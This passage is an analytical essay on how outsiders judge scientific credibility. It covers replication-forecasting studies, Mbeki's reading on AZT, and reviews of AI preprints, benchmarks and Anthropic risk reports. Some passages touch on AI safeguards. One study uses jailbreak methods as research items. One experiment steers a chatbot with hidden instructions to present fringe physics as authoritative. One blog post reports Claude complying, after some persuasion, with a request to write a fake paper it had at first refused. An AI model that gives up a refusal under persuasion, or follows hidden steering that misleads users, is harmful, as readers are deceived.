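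A low count like Weber's eight citations is not much of a warning either, because many sound papers go uncited. Collins and colleagues quote an estimate that about 40% of papers in science and engineering have no citations after five years. They made their own count in high-energy physics and found that 6% to 11% of published papers, depending on the branch, had no citations except from their own authors.

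Reading the citing papers takes more work than counting them, but it is more useful, and it doesn't require meeting a physicist. Three of the eight citations to Weber's paper were in Collins's own discussions of it, so a reader who followed them up could have found out what physicists thought. At least one of the papers citing the supernova paper was written to reduce its credibility.

When a paper makes a big enough claim, a lack of citations can suggest that specialists discount it. In 2008, three physicists posted a new analysis of the supernova data on arXiv that supported the original result. By 2015 it had been cited only once, in a footnote to a PhD thesis. Collins and colleagues point out that gravitational-wave physicists would hardly have ignored such an important finding if they had taken it at face value. An outsider could apply the same reasoning to any sensational claim that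 nobody has followed up, but only after some years have passed.

### Readers who predict replications

Filters and citation counts are only proxies for readers. Other researchers have tested actual readers by asking them to predict whether a published finding would replicate, meaning that a new test with new data would give a similar result. This does not test credibility in Collins's sense, because specialists may ignore a finding that replicates. But if papers carried no sign of their quality, readers would predict replication no better than chance.

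In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. Participants who read only short descriptions of the findings were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who were also told how strong the original evidence was. About half of the findings had replicated, so both groups did better than guessing.

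However, these participants had not read the papers. Experts had written the descriptions in plain language and put the statistics into words such as "moderate evidence". The extra eight points came from information about the original studies that few lay readers could have worked out.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, tested laypeople without this help. They showed 405 online workers the abstracts and methods of 89 psychology studies, copied straight from the journals, and about 50 people judged each study. The workers made an effort, correctly reporting the number of participants in 92% of responses and saying in two-thirds that they had at least a general idea of the findings.

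On average, they predicted that each of the 89 studies would replicate, but only 36 did, an accuracy of 40%. The studies they rated highest were no more likely to replicate than the others. They also trusted abstracts more when they found them easier to understand.

| How well the reader understood the abstract | Average predicted chance of replication | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| No idea | 61% | 52% |
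| A rough guess | 65% | 44% |
| A general idea | 70% | 41% |
| Clearly | 74% | 32% |

The fall in the last column may be partly due to chance, because Wang and colleagues found no significant decline when they compared whole studies instead of single responses. The rise in trust was clear in both comparisons. This rise fits Collins's suggestion that clear exposition gives readers an unearned feeling of understanding. Wang and colleagues suspect that the unedited journal text made the studies look careful and rigorous.

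The task was harder than ordinary reading because Wang and colleagues had removed the results sections, including information about the strength of the evidence, which had helped Hoogeveen's participants. The studies were also difficult to judge. Researchers in the field had been right only 58% of the time when they predicted which studies from the same collection would replicate.

People may do better if they can discuss what they read. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) tested this. Participants read a preprint, made a private estimate, saw and discussed the estimates of others in their group, and then revised their own. Beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and people with more experience of research methods 61%, with no significant difference in accuracy.

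These figures are less impressive than they look next to Wang's, because 19 of the 29 claims with usable replications had succeeded, so predicting success every time would have scored about 66%. The participants' estimates were also only weakly related to the outcomes. The experienced group were experts in judging social science, not in the subjects of the preprints, so the study cannot show whether specialists in those subjects would have done better.

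More accurate forecasts come from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA to assess findings in the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives a replication rate of 49% for 164 papers. Human forecasts pooled through structured discussion were up to 76% accurate, and those pooled through a betting market were up to 78% accurate. These results show that people can often predict whether a finding will replicate, but they don't carry over to the public because the programme recruited its forecasters for their expertise.

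SCORE also tried three automated methods, but none was consistently effective. Andrew Tyner, a scientist at the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times (2026) that the machine predictions were "still not that impressive". However, *The Language of Non Replicable Research* finds that the text of 299 studies in psychology and behavioural economics helps to predict replication, even after allowing for facts about the paper, its authors and the study's design.

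A public contest has since produced modest progress. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round, in which ten teams built automated systems and received 132 claims with details of each article and its key statistics. Every team scored worse than a rule that gave each claim a 50% chance of replicating. In the second round, nearly all the models beat that rule, according to a later preprint with the same title. Given one claim that replicated and one that did not, the median model would rank them correctly 66% of the time, up from 53%. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* adds that the models were still too confident about claims that failed to replicate.

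### Predicting which AI ideas will work

In AI research, a language model has beaten specialists at the related task of predicting which of two competing ideas did better on most of the benchmarks in a paper. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and summarized each idea without its results.

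They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. The model then chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea that appeared after its training data ended. Leading models without this training did about as well as chance, even with the same search tool.

To compare the trained model with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs on language processing. Most had published on the topic they judged. The experts' majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance, and the trained model was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain. Even when Wen and colleagues kept only the best-performing expert on each topic, chosen after seeing the scores, human accuracy rose only to 60%.

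Wen and colleagues checked whether the model was using a shortcut, such as favoring the newer idea, since a paper's new method usually beats the older ones it is compared with. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead the model to favor them either. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the model got 21 right (63.6%), which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

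This result counts against the view that experience in a field must beat reading about it, since the researchers had years of contact with colleagues and the model had only text. But the researchers worked from standard summaries, which gave them little chance to use what they knew about the people behind an idea. The task also suited the model, because the outcomes it learned from were all in published papers. Researchers' opinions of a paper are often unpublished, and Wen and colleagues did not ask the model to predict them.

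Before the special training, GPT-4.1 scored 38.8% when the search tool supplied only abstracts and 53.0% when it supplied summaries of whole papers. Wen and colleagues found that abstracts alone biased the model towards older ideas. Scores could fall well below 50% because the team counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to much smaller models, with training data from public leaderboards.

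### Language models and retracted papers

A retraction is closer to what Collins has in mind, because it records a judgement that readers cannot see in the paper's original text. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three language models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. He chose articles that had attracted a lot of attention online, so that news of their retraction was more likely to be in the models' training data. The models ran offline and could not look anything up.

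They recognized between 12% and 18% of the retractions. They often replied that the abstract gave no sign of a retraction, as though they had searched only the text in front of them. When they did identify a retracted article, they usually got the reasons partly or wholly wrong.

The models had still retained some information about retractions. All three recognized the same 14 retracted articles, while independent guesses would have produced less than one such agreement. In a much larger set of ordinary articles, they wrongly reported a retraction in about one answer in a thousand, but retractions are so rare that most of the reports were still false. When the models had the full texts of these articles, 55 of their 63 claims of retraction were wrong. Thelwall concludes that it seems safe to ignore such claims. A model's failure to mention a retraction is also very weak evidence that there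 was none.

Thelwall also asked the models to look for clear errors in the methods of the ordinary articles. The models flagged errors in most of the articles, and Google's Gemma 3 flagged them in at least 97% of those it judged from each journal. He checked 30 articles by hand and found only two in which the alleged error was plausible and more than trivial. A reader who relied on these warnings would therefore distrust most articles, usually without good reason.

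Journals announce retractions publicly, so a lack of access to private conversation cannot explain why the models missed them. Their training data probably included the information, but the models failed to connect it with the article. A model with web access could look up the notice, as a person could, so Thelwall's results apply to models working from memory. His choice of three models limits the results further.

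### What Collins and Thorne tested

Collins and Thorne give a reason to expect that even a model that remembers everything it has read will have trouble recognizing discounted papers. Language models learn from writing, and they have no access to the closed conversations in which physicists learned to dismiss articles like Clapham's. The problem should be worst for new work, because scientists discuss an idea before they write much about it.

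Collins and Thorne accept that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" using text alone. Mainstream physicists write little about the fringe journals or about detectors without a vacuum, so a model might learn to treat such topics as improbable. But Collins and Thorne think physicists would be uneasy about relying on such statistics, which would also count against any radical new idea.

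Collins and Thorne begin their paper with Clapham's article, but they did not show it to any model. They asked panels of chatbots two other questions, one of which was whether vaccines cause autism. Every chatbot answered no, and most mentioned Wakefield's discredited study. These answers did reflect how scientists regarded a paper, presumably because so many people had written about it. Collins and Thorne accept this, and suggest that developers may also have corrected the answers by hand.

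Collins and Thorne's other question, asked in April 2025, was a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original puzzle, a game show contestant picks one of three boxes. One box holds a car and the other two each hold a goat. The host opens a different box to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. They asked what the contestant should do if the game took place after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car.

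All 20 models recommended switching, and none mentioned that the contestant might prefer a goat. Collins and Thorne also received 14 answers from people. They discarded two that gave no explanation and two that disputed the original puzzle. The other ten all raised the possibility that a goat would be the better prize.

The result suggests that those models followed a familiar solution and missed a change in the situation. Collins and Thorne expected newer models to get it right within a year or two, once people had discussed the puzzle in print. Success or failure on the puzzle has little to do with whether a model can recognize a paper that specialists ignore. Their argument about private conversation may be correct, but neither experiment tests it.

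### A chatbot with ten fringe papers

In a separate 2026 study, Collins and colleagues gave fringe papers to a chatbot. Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, physicists at Cardiff University, picked ten viXra papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. No accepted theory explains the constant's value.

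For each topic, the team loaded the ten papers into a customized version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1. They instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. They did not retrain the model. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the rest of the work took only a few hours more.

The physicists then asked the customized chatbots and standard GPT-5.1 the same questions, and each physicist marked the answers out of ten. These are their marks on gravitational waves.

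| Question | Standard model | Model with fringe papers |
|---|---|---|
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 7 and 9 | 1 and 0 |
| What are they? | 7 and 9 | 0.5 and 2 |
| Is it possible to detect them? | 8 and 9 | 1 and 2 |
| Has anyone detected them? | 7 and 6 | 2 and 1 |
| Has LIGO detected them? | 8 and 7 | 2 and 2 |
| Are there other ways to detect them? | 8 and 10 | 2 and 1 |

On the fine structure constant, the standard model scored between 6 and 10, and the customized one scored mostly zeros. The same physicists chose the papers, wrote the questions and graded the answers, but the gaps are so wide that the result is hard to doubt.

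The experiment shows that someone can easily steer a chatbot towards fringe science, but it cannot show that the model is unable to recognize it, because the instructions ruled out the comparison that would have exposed the fringe work. A physicist who followed the same instructions would have given similar answers. To test whether the model can recognize fringe science, an experimenter could mix discounted papers with respected ones on the same subjects, leave out the labels, and ask the model how specialists regard each one.

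Without those instructions, the standard model mostly gave the mainstream answer. This is weak evidence that it could tell the two apart, because the questions were easy. As Collins and colleagues point out, mainstream science dominates online material about technical subjects, so a model that repeats the most common view will usually be right about settled physics. Weber's 1996 paper would be a harder test, since few people have written about it.

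Collins and colleagues also describe an informal trial that comes a little closer to testing judgement. They told several models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10, and asked them to write up the finding for a physics journal. Only one or two models noticed that the neutron star was over the limit of about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have identified such a heavy black hole, because the signal's frequency would have been too low. But these errors concern physics and the detector rather than anyone's reputation, and the prompt didn't ask the models whether the result was possible.

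The steering is itself a serious problem for outsiders, because a person using someone else's customized chatbot may not know that it contains hidden instructions. The team's non-physicists say they could not have told the fringe answers from the standard ones without help. The team did not test the answers on a wider group of lay readers, some of whom might have become suspicious. When the team asked whether a deeper law could explain the fine structure constant, the customized chatbot said yes and offered ten explanations, including sphere packing, chaos theory, knots in spacetime and the golden ratio. It presented them all as support for the same conclusion, but a reader who had never heard of viXra might still wonder why physics needed ten different explanations for one number.

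## Thabo Mbeki and the published literature on AZT

People who use somebody else's customized chatbot depend on that person's choice of papers. Thabo Mbeki was in a similar position in 1999, the year he became president of South Africa. He began to read about AZT, a drug that stops HIV from copying itself, and much of what he read was by campaigners against the drug. He concluded that scientists were divided over its safety, and from October 1999 to August 2000 his government gave this as a reason for not offering AZT to pregnant women.

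Martin Weinel, a sociologist whose doctorate Collins and Evans supervised, reconstructed what happened in *Technological Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2010), using documents and interviews with South African scientists. Mbeki did not answer his interview requests, so Weinel inferred some of what Mbeki read and when.

### A drug for pregnant women

In 1999 about 22% of the women attending South Africa's public antenatal clinics had HIV. Between 60,000 and 70,000 children were acquiring the virus each year, nearly all from their mothers. In an American trial published in 1994, 8.3% of babies became infected when mothers and newborns took AZT, compared with 25.5% with a placebo. But the treatment required several doses a day for weeks, and South Africa could neither afford nor administer it.

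In February 1998, researchers in Thailand reported a cheaper method. They gave women tablets only from the 36th week of pregnancy until delivery, which halved the risk of infection. Unlike most South African mothers, the Thai mothers did not breastfeed, but two trials in West Africa that allowed breastfeeding still found reductions of 37% and 38%.

Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, had the first of five pilot schemes running by September 1998. The following month the national and provincial health ministers decided not to fund them, saying the country could not afford them. The government kept to this explanation for the next year and did not publicly question the drug's safety.

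### How the papers reached Mbeki

In March 1999 Anthony Brink, a barrister who had taught himself about AZT, wrote in a South African newspaper that it was too poisonous to consider as a medicine. Desmond Martin, who led a society of HIV doctors, replied that AZT had side effects but its benefits were worth the risk, and called it "a medicine from heaven". Mbeki later told a journalist that this exchange had alerted him to the dispute.

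Mbeki said Brink had sent it to him. James Myburgh, who edits a South African news website, has evidence that Brink's writings reached him through a businessman promoting Virodene, a supposed cure for AIDS. Mbeki had championed Virodene against the judgement of the Medicines Control Council, the country's drug regulator.

By August Mbeki also had a set of papers by Peter Duesberg, an American biologist who had done distinguished work on viruses and cancer. Duesberg argued that HIV was harmless and that drugs, including AZT, caused AIDS. A few days before Mbeki spoke publicly, he received a long review by a group in Perth, Australia, led by Eleni Papadopulos-Eleopulos. The group claimed that AZT was highly toxic and could not work against HIV because the body does not convert enough of it into its active form.

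On 28 October 1999 Mbeki told the upper house of parliament that "a large volume of scientific literature" described AZT as a danger to health. He asked the health minister to find out the truth. He also urged members to read the literature on the internet, so that everyone could start "from the same base of information". In *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies*, Weinel (2009) quotes Mbeki's later account of working through the papers "with dictionaries all around me" and telephoning the minister to ask what words meant.

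Mbeki had learned enough vocabulary to impress other outsiders. On a visit to the United States in May 2000, he repeated the Perth group's main claim, telling reporters that scientists did not agree on whether the body activates AZT. The Washington Post credited him with an impressive breadth of scientific knowledge.

### What the papers said

Brink relied especially on four papers to argue that AZT was unacceptably toxic, and Weinel checked the originals. In one, Olivero and colleagues found that AZT caused tumours in the offspring of mice that received it while pregnant. Brink quoted their concern that children exposed to high doses might have a higher risk of cancer as adults. He left out the next sentence, in which they wrote that the need to prevent a potentially fatal disease should outweigh that risk.

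He treated a French study by Blanche and colleagues the same way. Among 1,754 mothers and their children, eight children developed a disorder of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and some died. Blanche and colleagues thought this serious enough to report, but recommended that doctors continue to give AZT on its own to prevent infection.

Other papers concerned a different use of the drug. *Duesberg, Mbeki and AZT* (de Saille, 2017) describes Concorde, a trial that followed 1,749 adults with HIV who had few or no symptoms. Half of them took a large daily dose of AZT for three years, and it did not slow their illness. The result was sound, and specialists took it seriously. It was a good argument against giving AZT alone to healthy-looking adults for years, but it had little bearing on whether about a month of tablets would protect a baby.

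Brink has continued to conflate the two uses of AZT. In *Martin Weinel's critique of Mbeki*, he defends the president by quoting researchers who called AZT toxic for AIDS patients, and he also cites Concorde. His own medical claims, including that AZT does not protect babies from HIV, are false. But many of the quotations come from real papers in respectable journals, and a reader who didn't ask how long the patients took the drug could easily think the quotations were about pregnancy.

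The rest of the apparent dispute came from Duesberg's theory, which was already outdated. He had first challenged the role of HIV in 1987. According to de Saille, the journal *Science* reviewed his arguments in 1994, interviewed experts on both sides and concluded that the evidence favoured HIV as the cause of AIDS. AIDS researchers had largely stopped answering him by the time Mbeki read his papers, but the papers were still easy to find online.

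The Perth review was the hardest of these for an outsider to judge. Mbeki told a newspaper that it had appeared in "a very senior scientific journal" and had "millions of references". In January 2000 he challenged Michael Cherry, a zoologist who also wrote for *Nature*, to assess it. Cherry had never heard of the journal. He searched a medical database, found 6,472 articles on AZT, and saw that the review omitted almost everything from the previous five years, when doctors were widely using the drug in pregnancy.

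Cherry was an outsider to AIDS research too, and anyone who looked at the dates in the reference list could have noticed the gap. But Weinel points out that Cherry knew from writing reviews himself what a good one looks like. He also needed help with the content from a pharmacologist and a virologist, who told him about two recent studies in which AZT alone had reduced the amount of virus in patients, contradicting the claim that it could not work.

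### What specialists agreed on

Specialists thought that a short course of AZT was worth the risk. In four placebo-controlled trials, the only harmful effect that was more common in babies exposed to AZT was a mild anaemia, which cleared up by 12 weeks of age. Researchers had followed 234 uninfected children from the American trial, about half of them exposed to AZT, for up to 5.6 years and found no ill effects from the drug. Nobody knew what might happen after 20 or 30 years. An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration discussed that uncertainty three weeks before Mbeki's speech, and the agency continued to endorse the drug.

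Weinel searched for peer-reviewed papers concluding that the risks of AZT in pregnancy outweighed the benefits, and found only the Perth review. That review was mainly about long-term treatment, so he had to infer its position on pregnancy. He also found that the American and South African regulators had both licensed AZT for use in pregnancy, and that the World Health Organization listed it as an essential medicine.

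This counts against the strongest version of Collins's claim. Weinel had a degree in African studies and no medical training, yet he could establish what specialists thought largely from journals, licences and the transcript of a meeting. He had advantages over Mbeki, since he was working years later, could ask specialists whether he had missed anything, and knew from sociology that a few dissenting papers do not amount to a controversy. Still, most of what Mbeki overlooked was in print in 1999, and some of it was in the papers that Brink had quoted.

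The French study is a better example of knowledge that outsiders lacked. In March 2000 Mbeki cited it in a letter that compared AZT to thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. A senior South African scientist told Weinel that the study had worried specialists too. Groups in the United States and Europe rechecked their data on exposed children and met to compare results. None found the disorder nearly as often as the French had. The published reviews that Weinel cites on this point date from 2000, so someone reading the French paper when Mbeki made his speech would have struggled to find out how much weight to give it.

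### Weinel's test for a counterfeit controversy

A government has more room to follow its own preferences when there is a real scientific dispute than when there is a consensus, so it is useful to recognize disputes that exist only in public. In *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, Weinel (2008) proposes four criteria for a genuine controversy and treats any controversy that fails one of them as counterfeit. He introduces them with a hypothetical in which he wakes up convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer and tells the newspapers.

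| Criterion | What it asks | The AZT case |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual continuity | Is the claim meant to fit with existing science? | Passes, because drug toxicity is an ordinary scientific subject |
| Expertise | Did the person who started the controversy learn the subject among specialists, or through long practice? | Fails, because Mbeki had only read about it |
| Constitutive work | Does research or similar work support the claim? | Arguable, because the Perth group reviewed other people's research and reported none of their own |
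| Explicit argument | Are specialists still arguing about the claim? | Fails, because Weinel found one dissenting paper and no dissenting regulator |

In 2000, South Africa's health minister sent provincial health departments a book chapter claiming that the Illuminati, aliens and the CIA had created HIV. This is one of the few claims that fail the first criterion.

In 2008 Weinel based his case on Mbeki's lack of expertise. Mbeki's defence was that he had made no claims about AZT and had only reported that other people's views existed. Weinel replies that Mbeki created the controversy by deciding the literature deserved attention. This is true of the political controversy, but the claims came from other people. One scientist Weinel interviewed called Duesberg "a giant in retrovirology". If Duesberg had made the same speech, it would have been much harder to dismiss for lack of expertise,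 although the change of speaker would have made no difference to how dangerous AZT was.

The fourth criterion, which Weinel applies most fully in his thesis, avoids this problem because it does not depend on who is speaking. But a government using it cannot tell a mistaken dissenter from one who is ahead of everyone else. Weinel accepts this weakness. He intends the test only for governments that must act now, and would let new findings reopen a closed question. The French study, new in 1999, might have reopened this one, but its researchers still supported giving AZT.

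The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine fails the test of constitutive work. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper described 12 children, and the parents of eight said behavioural problems had begun soon after the vaccination. Weinel accepts that Wakefield knew the subject well enough to pass the test of expertise. But when Wakefield told the press that the vaccine might cause autism, he went beyond his own paper, which included the sentence "We did not prove an association". The Perth review contained no such admission, and readers had to look at other papers to see what was wrong with it.

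### Whether politics chose his reading

Collins assumes that Mbeki went wrong because he did not know how specialists regarded the papers, but Mbeki had several chances to find out. One of Weinel's interviewees recalled that Mbeki had asked a group of South African scientists about Duesberg's papers a couple of months before the speech, and that the contact ended quickly when they criticized what he was reading.

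In November 1999, after the speech, the Medicines Control Council reported to the health minister that the benefits of AZT for pregnant women far outweighed the known risks. She said she would wait for the final report. She rejected a later version for paying too little attention to side effects, and never published the final one, which arrived by February 2000. Mbeki had promised Cherry to admit any mistake publicly. When Cherry's criticisms of the Perth review arrived, Mbeki passed them to the Perth group, who wrote a rebuttal, and he took no part in the exchange that followed.

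Mbeki then appointed a panel to advise him on AIDS. About half of its 33 members were dissidents who doubted that HIV causes AIDS or that drugs like AZT help. A scientist told Weinel that these 16 or so were roughly all the dissidents in the world, while the other members were a small sample of the world's mainstream researchers. The panel could not agree, and its report set out two opposing sets of recommendations.

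By the spring of 2000, Mbeki certainly knew that most AIDS researchers rejected the people he was reading. He wrote to other heads of state that scientists were trying to silence a minority, and compared this to the way apartheid had treated its opponents. He thought researchers had closed the question in 1984 without hearing the other side. This was wrong, because *Science* published Duesberg's objections in 1988, and one of Weinel's interviewees heard Duesberg present them at an American university that year. But Mbeki did have the information that primary source knowledge is supposed to leave out. He knew the dissidents had little credibility and took this as evidence that the field had treated them unfairly.

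de Saille suggests a political reason why the dissidents appealed to him. Their work lent scientific support to his aim of freeing South Africa from Western control and finding local solutions to its problems. Weinel declines to say why Mbeki questioned AZT, which he thinks sociology cannot establish.

A defender of Collins could answer that hearing the specialists' verdict is different from having spent years among them. Somebody who had sat through the arguments with Duesberg in the 1980s would have known that researchers had considered his claims. This is plausible, but a president doesn't have years to spend that way, and in practice can only ask specialists and decide whether to believe them. Mbeki did ask, so more contact of that kind would probably not have changed his mind. Collins's explanation suits the members of parliament better. Mbeki sent them to the internet, where they would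 have found many alarming papers and little to show which ones researchers had stopped answering. Nobody has reported how many of them looked, or what they concluded.

Collins answers the political objection by saying that Mbeki should have stated any such reasons openly. Weinel suggests that he could have said he did not want to depend on foreign drug companies, or preferred to spend the money on something else. Voters could then have argued with him. This is a reasonable standard for what Mbeki should have said, but it does not show that contact with specialists would have corrected him.

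The government had an openly political reason, since it maintained throughout that it could not afford the programme, so it is difficult to say how much harm the misreading did. According to de Saille, Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that about 330,000 people died between 2000 and 2005 because South Africa failed to provide adequate treatment, though Mbeki and others dispute the number. Weinel takes from the same study an estimate that about 35,000 babies were infected unnecessarily in those years. Collins and colleagues give a much smaller figure than 330,000 in their 2017 paper. The 330,000 covers AIDS treatment in general, so any count confined to mothers and babies would be far lower.

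Weinel had earlier made a rough estimate of 105,000 infected babies in three years, assuming that a national programme would have halved infections from 1999 onwards. The estimate is almost certainly too high, because even in 2004, two years after the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide such a programme, only about 15% of the women who needed the drugs received them.

All these estimates measure the harm from delay, whatever its cause. The argument about AZT's safety lost its importance in August 2000, when the government chose nevirapine, a cheaper drug, for a small trial programme. By then almost 22 months had passed since the health ministers refused to fund the pilot schemes. Weinel blames the misrepresentation of expert advice for six of those months, counting from the regulator's final report, and concludes that the main obstacles were political.

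## AI papers and laboratory reports read without their context

Mbeki was wrong about the standing of the journal that published the Perth group's review, but asking about it was sensible. Readers of AI research often have less evidence of a paper's quality, because researchers and companies post most new work online before anyone outside has reviewed it, much of it as preprints on arXiv. Companies also publish their own reports, including system cards, which describe a new model's tests, abilities and risks.

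People who read these documents every week know roughly how far to trust them, but that knowledge is seldom in the documents themselves. Most of it can be explained, and researchers have measured some of it and published the results.

### What arXiv and the conferences check

arXiv's moderators do not check whether a paper's results are right. Several conferences may later turn the paper down, or one may give it a prize, and unless the authors add a note, the copy on the server looks the same either way.

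In October 2025 arXiv stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) unless they had already passed peer review at a journal or conference. *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, attributes the rule to the volume of poor AI-written submissions. In 2026 arXiv began banning authors for one year if they submit AI-generated content they have not checked.

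Since arXiv's 2025 rule took effect, any survey of a computer science topic posted there should have passed peer review, while a paper announcing a new experiment on the same topic may not have. A newcomer would probably guess the opposite. This matters because an outsider could have learned from a review article that physicists had rejected Weber's detections. Anyone looking for a similar guide to an AI dispute can check when arXiv received it to judge whether it was likely peer reviewed.

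The Virginia researcher wanted to know how little effort it took to produce an absurd paper that looked legitimate at first glance. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 refused a few times but complied after some persuasion. Weber's late papers looked respectable because a trained physicist had written them, but producing a respectable-looking paper now takes almost no effort.

Acceptance at a conference, where AI researchers publish most of their reviewed work, is a better sign, but a noisy one. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted a little over a fifth of the papers, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 35%. Each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers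 and got a similar result. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 programme, later found no correlation between accepted papers' review scores and how often other researchers cited them.

A researcher who has served on these committees will not give much weight to an acceptance or a rejection. But the experiments are public, and anyone can learn this from them in ten minutes.

### Why benchmark scores flatter models

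Most AI papers and system cards report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly all of it. After that, a small difference between two scores may reflect chance or a few faulty questions. Problems also leak online, where the next model may train on them and their answers.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* (2025), Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, recalls a comparison that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis discussed in April 2025. Models did far worse on competition problems when researchers tested them within six hours of the contest, too soon for a company to have trained on those problems. The new problems may have been harder, though, so training on older problems may not explain the whole drop.

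Companies can also raise a model's test score without anyone seeing the questions. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains in a January 2026 note that any task a computer can mark automatically can also be used for training. Companies train heavily on such tasks. To avoid overstating how useful a model is, METR would have to make its test tasks more realistic than the ones companies train on, which he says is hard.

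A careful reader can find all of this in print, but it rarely appears beside the score, so the reader has to know to look for it.

### What companies keep back

Somebody who doubts a preprint can often repeat the experiment. Company reports are harder to check because many of them depend on internal data.

For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports that discuss how much its own AI speeds up its research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its models, and METR thought the results gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not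 see, such as internal test suites.

In its public report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares this with the private version that METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

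The public wording was accurate, so careful reading would not have exposed a mistake, but it left out how close the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

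On the same day, METR published its own findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

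On the benchmark index behind this estimate, scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

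Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. A committee of British MPs asked for the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

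On the day METR published, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. The summary line left out "well-specified tasks", an avoidable omission because METR had printed the phrase. No reporter could have supplied the redacted evidence, though, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that even Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what it meant.

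Redaction differs from the problem Collins describes, because Anthropic's evidence was already written down. Like Collins, METR's staff learned by talking to insiders for weeks, but they needed a formal agreement to get access, and the company could then delete part of what they wrote. An outsider who makes friends in the field may become better at judging which claims to believe but still never see the data.

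### METR's time-horizon chart

METR is better known for a chart, first published in March 2025, that has become one of the most shared in AI. It plots each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled about every six or seven months over the long run.

To place a model on the chart, METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long each one takes a skilled professional. It runs the model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

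METR puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes for 50% success but only 1 hour 10 minutes for 80% success. The curve relating success to task length has two parameters, so these two figures determine the rest of it. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the time a task takes a person, the odds of success are (h/t)^k, where k is about 0.6 for this model.

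| Time the task takes a skilled person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

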